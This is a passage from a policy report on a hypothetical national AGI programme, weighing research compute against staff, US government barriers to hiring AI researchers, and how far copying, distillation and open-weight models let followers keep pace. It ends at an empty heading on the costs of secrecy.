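The spending data cover only one period for each company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed. But the ratio differs almost threefold between companies, and a company's ratio presumably changes a lot between a year with a very large training run, such as GPT-4.5, and a year without one.

The assumption does more damage to the near-zero estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but that is not much evidence for it because training compute is on both sides.

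Other evidence, including methods whose effects depend on scale and developers' derisking runs, still supports the idea that experiments must grow with the final run. It is unknown how strictly researchers and experiments have to grow together.

### A middle case

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) assumes that the elasticity is 1 rather than estimating it, and takes the weights from US industry statistics. Research and development organisations pay about 80% of their value added as wages, which leaves a weight of 0.20 for capital, in this case computers.

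With that weight, doubling compute raises research output by only 15%. If computing resources doubled every two years, output would double every ten years, about the rate at which AI patents and papers have grown. Scores on AI benchmarks have improved faster, doubling roughly every two and a half to three years on the measures that Douglas and Verstyuk compiled. They suggest that one reason is that the share of computing resources devoted to AI has risen, though they had assumed it was constant.

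A weight of 0.20 on compute does not fit AI companies well. At an elasticity of 1, an organisation that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight. MiniMax and Z.ai each spend about 70% of their budget for staff and experiments on compute, which implies a weight of about 0.7. At that weight, halving a programme's staff reduces its research effort by 19%, and 35% more experiment compute would make up the loss. At a weight of 0.20, halving the staff would reduce research effort by 43%.

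An elasticity of 1 is a convenient assumption for a budget office because it lies between the two estimates and lets the office use spending shares in place of the missing weights, but little direct evidence supports it.

### What published discoveries used

Individual discoveries also show what research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and recorded how much hardware the researchers had.

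Experiments differ in how long they run and how many chips they need at once. Testing a new network design may take weeks of training on a few chips. Testing a method for splitting a model across thousands of chips may take only a few minutes, but researchers need all of those chips to do it.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.1 |
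| PTD-P, for splitting training across many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | Not reported |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | Not reported |

Barnett mainly asked how much a legal cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. A cap at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s (about $360,000 at Berg and Ho's price) would have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that neither such caps alone nor US export controls on chips were likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

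The result for eight H100s probably overstates what a small programme could do, because it excludes innovations with no hardware figure. Barnett's full list has 13 of these among its 36 innovations, and ten of the 13 used more than 10²² FLOP. One of the ten is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its experiments used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a year and a half at 40% utilisation. Including the missing innovations would probably bring the share that are practical on eight chips below half.

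Compute requirements have also grown quickly. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the hardware available grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as the transformer paper. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is too much for most university groups, but a national programme could run such an experiment in about a month on a small part of its cluster.

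### Why companies use so much more

The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 7% of the compute used to train GPT-4. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, they would cost a little over $3 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute, excluding final training runs.

Barnett gives several reasons the catalogue understates how much compute research used. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked. If only one idea in twenty succeeds and each failure uses as much compute as a success, the compute behind a discovery is twenty times the published figure. Papers also leave out many preliminary tests and the earlier research that a discovery builds on.

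Many papers also do not test their method on a large model, though the catalogue includes a few such tests. The experiments that introduced "fill-in-the-middle", a training method that helps models complete gaps in text or code, used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check the method for its own models, so confirming the published idea took more compute than the original experiments.

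Barnett's list also excludes post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. OpenAI probably spent much of its $4.5 billion on such work, or on generating data, which is not a search for new methods.

The published figures are therefore lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. The same discoveries might have been possible with less compute than that, because researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones earlier. Many of these papers came from companies with plenty of compute, where researchers had little reason to use less.

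This suggests that a national programme should treat finding ideas and confirming them as separate costs. Small teams can still search fairly cheaply, and seven of the 36 innovations came from academic groups, but confirming results on large models takes a cluster that those teams don't have. A government could fund many groups with tens or hundreds of chips each and reserve part of its main cluster for testing their best ideas, without first hiring all the researchers itself.

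### What researchers asked for in 2022

For *The Main Resource Is the Human*, Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers what they would do first if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled. Of the 410 who responded, 52% would have hired more people, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. About a fifth would have bought more or better compute, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data.

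Other answers support this. Asked why their most important project had succeeded, 90% of respondents credited specialised knowledge, talent or skills, and 52% credited large amounts of compute. They rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. But more than three quarters of those who had revised a project cited trouble getting enough compute, so compute shortages seem to have changed projects more often than they stopped them.

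*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same survey, reports more than 500 participants and also finds more concern about talent and data than about compute.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. CSET ran it in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out (CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's archive). Two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and many did research that didn't need a large model. Their answers also reflect the prices they faced, and a university project can add a doctoral student for far less than an AI company pays a leading researcher.

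CSET found that respondents who already used a lot of compute worried more than others about not having enough, and more often made it their first priority for extra money. A national programme would be much more like these heavy users than like a typical university project, so the 52% who wanted to hire first are weak evidence for how it should spend its next dollar.

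## Why governments struggle to hire AI researchers

A programme that buys a large cluster needs people to run experiments on it, and most of the people who can do this well already work for companies that pay several times what a government is allowed to pay. Slow hiring, rules on company shares, security clearances, limits on publishing and a shortage of chips also keep researchers out of government. Most of the evidence is American and mostly concerns jobs testing AI models or modernising government computer systems, because no US agency has yet tried to recruit a team to build a frontier model.

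### The pay gap

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, lists the limits on US federal pay. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, topped out at $195,200 in 2025. The Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of posts that mostly need Senate confirmation, topped out at $250,600. An agency can add a bonus of 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, but total pay for someone on the General Schedule normally can't exceed $250,600.

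Even the most junior researchers at the leading companies earn more than the federal pay cap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. The Federation of American Scientists found in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that people joining AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the federal cap, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more.

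| Position | Pay per year | Multiple of the General Schedule cap |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule cap | $195,200 | 1 |
| Usual federal maximum with bonuses | $250,600 | 1.3 |
| Junior research scientist, OpenAI or Anthropic | About $350,000 | 1.8 |
| Median software engineer at AI companies | Over $500,000 | 2.6 |
| Senior AI researcher | About $976,000 or more | 5 |

The largest offers are far outside this range. Mahmood cites a 2025 report that Meta offered up to $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence laboratory. Such packages usually consist mostly of shares paid out over several years, so the figure isn't comparable to a salary. These offers go to only a handful of people, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a whole team.

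The pay gap between government and industry also depends on the country. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, roughly what the US government can pay. OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A Chinese state laboratory that recruited from companies like DeepSeek would therefore have a smaller gap to close, at least for junior staff.

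### What 500 senior researchers would cost

Paying 500 senior researchers $976,000 each, five times the General Schedule cap, would cost $488 million a year. The next table compares the cost of a team of 500 at different levels of average pay with a budget of $100 billion a year.

| Average pay | Cost of 500 people | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $195,200 (the cap) | $98 million | 0.1% |
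| $976,000 (five times the cap) | $488 million | 0.5% |
| $2 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 million | $5 billion | 5% |
| $20 million | $10 billion | 10% |

Paying the market rate instead of the cap would cost an extra $390 million a year. At Berg and Ho's price of $45,000 a chip, that is the price of about 8,700 H100s, whereas the whole budget would buy around 1.8 million with 80% of it spent on hardware. On the opening section's reasoning, if nearly all the budget would otherwise go on chips for the final run, the $488 million team has to raise compute efficiency by only about 0.5% to be worth its pay. (The team would also need chips for its experiments, which cost far more than its salaries.)

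The market rate would probably rise once the state started bidding, because experienced frontier researchers are scarce and their employers would make counter-offers. If the competition doubled the price, the team would still cost only 1% of the budget. Private research would lose some of what the programme gained, much as private developers lose access to scarce chips when the state buys them.

For a programme of this size, the main obstacle is rules such as the pay cap, rather than a lack of money. A Congress willing to appropriate $100 billion could exempt the programme from the cap in the same law. Small agencies, by contrast, are short of money. One with $15 million a year could afford 15 senior researchers at $976,000 each, with almost nothing left for computers or other staff.

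### Slow hiring

Normal federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies have to rank candidates under detailed rules meant to prevent favouritism. For technical AI roles, the Office of Personnel Management has approved "direct-hire authority" until 2028, which lets agencies skip many of the usual steps. But the institute's report on emergency staffing found that even the expedited routes it examined routinely take three to six months.

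The US Tech Force is the largest recent test. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 to recruit early-career technologists for one or two years, with a goal of 1,000 in the first cohort. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the time that all 1,000 might be hired by the end of March, but the published plan was for a pilot group in spring and a full cohort by September.

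| Date | People at work |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | 10, with another 170 to 190 hired but not yet started |
| June 2026 | About 60 |
| 17 November 2026 | About 500 |

The May figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), and the later ones from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The total of 10 was accurate in May but is now badly out of date. After eleven months the programme had reached 500 people, half its goal but still twice as many as the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired in about a year.

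Hiring was delayed even though more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. In a memo of 2 June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including some from other schemes, were ready to hire. OPM screened applicants centrally, but each agency had to choose its own recruits, complete the paperwork and pay the salaries from its existing budget. Nextgov/FCW reported that personnel offices were unused to hiring from a central list and unsure which rules applied. The Presidential Management Fellows, an earlier scheme with a similar design, had the same weakness. In the ten years before it closed, on average half of its finalists never got a federal job.

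Tech Force recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000, which is high for early-career government staff, so pay was less of an obstacle. The scheme shows that the government can attract young engineers with salaries near the top of its normal pay scale, but is much weaker evidence about researchers who could earn a million dollars elsewhere. The government had also pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers the year before, so the 500 recruits replace only about one in forty of them.

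### Company shares

AI companies give employees much of their pay as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's, in instalments. Employees typically lose unvested units when they leave, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) explains. Someone who leaves for a government job therefore gives up part of the pay promised for earlier work and also takes a lower salary.

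Two US criminal laws make it harder for the government to hire AI researchers. Section 209 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking outside pay for their government work, and section 208 bars them from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) feared that recruits on leave from a company would break section 209 if their shares kept vesting. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this problem "an existential challenge" for the Tech Force, because nearly everyone it wanted from the private sector would hold unvested shares.

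In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel largely removed that obstacle in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). Its lawyers concluded that shares awarded before someone joins the government can generally keep vesting during unpaid leave, because the company is paying for past work. Their example was a junior engineer from a large listed company with many lines of business. They did not consider the special features of start-up shares, and they assumed the engineer would stay out of any matter affecting the company.

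That last assumption would rarely hold in a national AGI programme. A researcher on leave from OpenAI would be helping to build a rival to OpenAI's main product, or advising on contracts that OpenAI might win. Almost any important decision could change the value of the researcher's shares. The opinion is therefore much more useful to an agency that wants to modernise its payment system than to one that wants to train a frontier model. Researchers joining an AGI programme might have to sell their shares and give up any unvested ones, and the state would have to compensate them to attract many.

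### Clearances and citizenship

Researchers need a security clearance to work on military or intelligence uses of AI. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the fourfold annual growth trend continues, the largest training runs could quadruple in size while a researcher waits for clearance. Past drug use can also disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying.

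Security clearances take months partly because of how agencies set priorities. No law requires them to take that long, and agencies have cleared political appointees within weeks or days. The Institute for Law & AI recommends interim clearances, which let people with no obvious problems start work while the full investigation continues. A programme with the president's backing could probably get this treatment for its first recruits, though personnel offices may struggle to do the same for hundreds of people.

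The requirement that cleared staff be US citizens is more restrictive, because a large share of AI experts in the United States are not citizens. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Companies can hire these researchers for their main projects, but a classified state programme can't, even if it offers higher pay.

A programme could reduce the problem by keeping most algorithmic research unclassified and requiring clearance only for military applications, the largest models or the most valuable discoveries, though this would make secrets harder to protect. Some agencies also require citizenship for jobs that involve much unclassified work. The federal centre that tests AI models requires all its employees to be citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

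### Publishing and access to chips

Researchers build their reputations partly by publishing. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a public laboratory could offer more freedom than AI companies, which keep much of their best work secret. But in June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told its testing centre to stop publishing results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the letter, so any ban may have been partial or brief. Even so, reports of a ban make the promise of open research less credible to researchers considering a job at the centre.

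An AGI programme would have strong reasons to restrict publication, since rivals could use its discoveries. It could let its staff choose what to work on, but it probably could not let them publish the results.

Public agencies also have few chips for their researchers to use. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated what the testing centre would need to carry out all its assigned work. Its $84 million budget sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year, enough to rent around 325 H100s continuously at $2 an hour. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more than twice as much on experiment compute as on pay. The estimate isn't necessarily too low, since testing finished models takes much less compute than inventing new methods, but the comparison shows that a researcher used to a company cluster would find little compute at a typical agency.

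A national programme would have enough chips for its researchers' experiments unless it reserved them all for the final training run. If it set aside a quarter of the 1.8 million H100s that $100 billion could buy, each of its 500 researchers would have nearly 900 for experiments.

### The testing centre's experience

The closest thing the US government has to an in-house team of frontier AI specialists is a centre within NIST, its standards agency. The government founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

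The staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show that a public body can attract excellent people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including a former head of model alignment at OpenAI. But it has had only about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year. The Institute for Progress assumes that a technical employee paid $195,200 costs about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, the entire budget would cover about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. At the end of September, the centre's careers page listed all six of its teams as not hiring.

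Its leadership has been unstable too. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. According to the Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, the Commerce Department then gave the job to Chris Fall, a former energy official, while Burns was still being onboarded. Fall left after about three months. Pay and hiring law played no part in this episode, but replacing a frontier researcher who was willing to take the post may discourage others from leaving a company for a similar offer.

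Britain has given a far larger share of government spending to its equivalent, the AI Security Institute. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its own centre if it matched that share, more than 50 times the centre's current budget. The comparison doesn't cover what the British institute pays each researcher, so it can't show whether higher salaries explain the institute's size. But it suggests that the American centre is small partly because Congress and the administration have chosen to fund it at its current level.

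### Contractor-run laboratories and special hiring powers

Governments can avoid civil-service pay and hiring rules by having another organisation employ the researchers. The United States has long done this through federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit organisations run under contract. Caltech, for example, manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Staff at these centres are not civil servants, so the centres can set pay closer to market rates and hire without the federal process.

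The Federation of American Scientists proposed such a laboratory for the Commerce Department, mainly to evaluate AI and study its security. Setting one up takes about 12 to 18 months. For example, the government gave notice of its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the final contract in September 2014. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they become eight times bigger in 18 months. The sponsoring agency also needs enough experts of its own to judge the work. The Energy Department supervises its laboratories more closely, which has led to complaints of micromanagement.

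Existing centres have far smaller budgets than AI companies. The Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-backed centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and $130 million a year, or $186,000 per person to cover everything, including buildings and equipment. The legal form would allow a national programme to pay $976,000, but Congress would still have to approve a much larger budget.

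Existing special hiring powers could work faster. OPM can grant "critical position pay" above the usual maximum, and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal pay rules. Mahmood suggests extending the Pentagon's power to other agencies for up to 20 AI experts each. Those experts would be useful for advising ministers or supervising contracts, but assembling a team of 500 this way would take 25 agencies.

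A pay scale written for AI specialists would suit a large programme better. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one for national security jobs, exempt from the existing pay caps, in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* Congress has already made a similar exception for military cybersecurity staff. One drawback is that experienced civil servants might resent new colleagues who earn five times as much. Nextgov/FCW reported similar worries about the Tech Force, where recruits with little experience enter at a high grade.

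### Borrowing people from companies

In a secondment, an employee works for the government for a limited time and then returns to their employer. The main US law governing secondments, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, non-profits and contractor-run laboratories but excludes for-profit companies, where most frontier researchers work. The Pentagon has a separate exchange scheme that includes companies. The Tech Force also planned to borrow experienced managers from its partners, but in May only three or four were being processed.

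Researchers can also work for the government part-time. "Special government employees" can work for up to 130 days a year without leaving their company. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts for national security, but Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that it had no funding of its own and no basis in law. A reserve might help a government respond to an emergency, but training a frontier model takes sustained work by people who know the system well, and a researcher available for 130 days a year would miss much of it.

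Researchers seconded from a company also have divided loyalties. The company may send people it can spare, and they will return with knowledge of the state's methods. If the programme competes with the company, conflict-of-interest rules are hardest to satisfy for the people the programme most wants.

### Buying the work of a whole laboratory

A government can avoid most of these difficulties by contracting with existing developers. Researchers stay at their company and keep their shares and pay, and the company already has the software, data and experience that a new team would have to build. The U.S.-China Commission recommended this approach in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's staff and other non-compute costs came to $2.9 billion in 2025. Even if an organisation of that size cost the government twice as much, it would take only about 6% of a $100 billion budget, plus the company's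 profit.

Contracting research to a company would give the government less control than hiring its own researchers. The company could assign its best researchers to its own products, keep general methods for itself, or charge the government for experiments it would have run anyway. Foreign staff would still need permission to do classified work. Contracts would reduce the number of researchers the government has to hire, but it would still need enough skilled employees to notice these problems.

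A government could go further and take over a laboratory. It would get the chips, the code and the trained models. Unlike a contract, a takeover could also give it full authority over what the team works on. But the researchers could resign, and that authority would be worth little if the best of them left for a rival. If they became ordinary federal employees, a senior researcher's pay would fall by 80%, and they would come under the rules on shares and outside income. To keep the team together, the government would probably have to leave the laboratory as a separate company or contractor, maintain pay and replace the shares with something of similar value. It would also have to compensate the owners.

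### Whether people would work for less

Some researchers will accept much lower pay. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs to gain more freedom, despite drastically lower salaries. Mahmood argues that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission and start-up atmosphere. The testing centre's staff are an example in government, and Burns was apparently ready to join them.

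A large cluster would strengthen the state's offer, since researchers often move from universities to companies where they have more compute. Nearly 900 H100s per researcher would appeal to academics who share a few dozen. If experiments can partly replace people, as some estimates in the previous section suggest, the chips would also make each recruit more productive.

But companies can also offer a large cluster and a sense of mission, and they pay five times as much. Public service has an image problem among young technologists. In 2018, government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. A testing centre needs only a few dozen people who care unusually strongly about public service, and hiring them doesn't show that an AGI programme could recruit hundreds more.

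The mission might also repel some of the people who care least about money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested. He left because he worried that AI could end humanity. A government might have been able to hire him on a public salary to test dangerous models, but probably not to help win a race to AGI.

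## Copying other developers' algorithms, and keeping one's own secret

A programme that can't hire enough researchers can still use methods discovered elsewhere. Any number of developers can use the same method at once, whereas a chip does one job at a time for whoever controls it.

Suppose researchers find a method that raises compute efficiency by 10%. For the programme in the previous section, with 1.8 million H100s, this is worth 180,000 more chips, or $8.1 billion at Berg and Ho's price. The five leading American developers had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the companies use half of those for research and training, sharing the method with them gives the country the equivalent of another 305,000 chips, worth nearly $14 billion.

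Sharing a finished model has a similar effect. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to make K3 open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters, so that other organisations could run it on their own chips.

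### How ideas reach a follower

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using the leaders' work. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because the tenfold gap remains if both adopt the same method.

Publications are the cheapest source of ideas, but everyone can read them. DeepSeek has published several methods that save compute, including a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and its richer American competitors can use them too. Those competitors share less of their own work. Aschenbrenner wrote in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances by 2024.

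Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to the much smaller French developer Mistral, but others move from universities to the companies with the most compute. A government that pays a fifth of the market rate could easily lose more ideas this way than it gains.

A follower can also reconstruct a method from hints. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much training compute. Knowing that the problem was solvable helped, because it justified the effort.

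Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. Epoch has also heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

R1 is the best-known evidence that a follower can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but the LessWrong post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 fell short of OpenAI's reasoning models on the tasks the author used. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched o1 on those tasks.

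Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai spend several times as much on experiments as on final runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to find out what works. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value doesn't measure compute, but such a small effect gives little reason to expect copying to offset a tenfold gap.

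### Training on a stronger model's output

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each.

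Buying that much text would cost very little. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, 100 billion tokens cost $2 million, about what two senior researchers earn in a year. A law-abiding government would find it harder to get the model owner's permission.

The distilled Qwen models' scores show how much ability remains as the student model gets smaller. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

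| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score, but on AIME it keeps little more than a third. The compute savings also vary by benchmark. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several times over on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

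A state that wants a generally capable model can't count on savings measured on one mathematics test, and the evidence on broad ability is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

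Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute followers need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Followers still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well across many kinds of task, and the leaders can withhold their best models or offer them only to chosen customers. Epoch AI therefore expects companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute to stay behind the frontier, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to change that.

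### How far behind the best open models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models roughly measures what a government gets by waiting. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of leading open models on a broad index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

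Kimi looked even better on another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis. Willison reported that Kimi scored 55 on the day Moonshot launched it, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

Other tests show longer lags. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured models' hacking ability for Epoch AI in October 2026 and found that the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on tests with private questions.

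*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. CAISI, the American testing centre, rated GLM-5.2 equal in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad index, December 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
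| Raschka | Same index, best American open model | 6 months (Amazon Ergo) |
| Epoch AI | Broad index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

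The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models score well partly because they were tuned for well-known tests. A state that wants a model for unfamiliar work should probably expect a lag nearer the upper end of the range. Raschka points out that the leaders may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

A lag of a few months is compatible with Epoch AI's view that copying doesn't close a tenfold compute gap. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on a general capability index after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August after roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that compute estimate is speculative. Moonshot had nearly matched a model more than five months old with about an eleventh of the compute, but by then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached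 154.

Progress shared by all developers probably explains part of that saving. If compute efficiency improves four- to tenfold a year, it improves two- to threefold in those five and a half months. The remaining factor of four to six is about what distillation might save, but Moonshot may instead have had better methods or data.

A government content to be three to ten months behind could therefore download a model and skip the training run. It would need chips to run the model and some staff to adapt it. The weights don't come with the training data or the full recipe, so improving on the model would still take research. Developers could also stop releasing weights. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered over releasing its own. An American programme might refuse to build on Chinese weights, which would leave it with Amazon's Ergo and a six-month lag.

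Waiting to copy other developers' algorithms makes the least sense for a government that wants to reach AGI first. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

### The case for guarding secrets

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that getting American laboratories' algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He based this estimate on several years of projected efficiency gains that outsiders could no longer read about. By comparison, he thought US export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories.

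Harris and Harris came to a similar view in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), after interviewing more than 100 specialists. Researchers at leading laboratories told them that some individual insights could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In their hypothetical example, a stolen insight cuts the cost of training a model from $10 billion to $1 billion.

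Insights that large are probably rare. Epoch AI gives only one possible example, reasoning models. Harris and Harris credit three published techniques in DeepSeek-V3 with a combined gain of more than ten times. That is possible but unsettled, because estimates for mixture of experts alone range from 2 to 20 times. If better data accounts for much of recent progress, another developer could learn how to prepare the data in a ten-minute conversation but would not get the data itself.

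Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked. Open models have instead stayed within months of the frontier. The secrets may have leaked, followers may have rediscovered or distilled what they needed, or the secrets may have been worth less than he thought. Benchmark scores don't show which explanation is right. Harris and Harris think the United States should assume that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret American laboratories have. They rely heavily on unnamed officials and researchers, whose accounts outsiders can't check.

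The United States would still have its hardware if all its algorithms leaked. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### What secrecy costs

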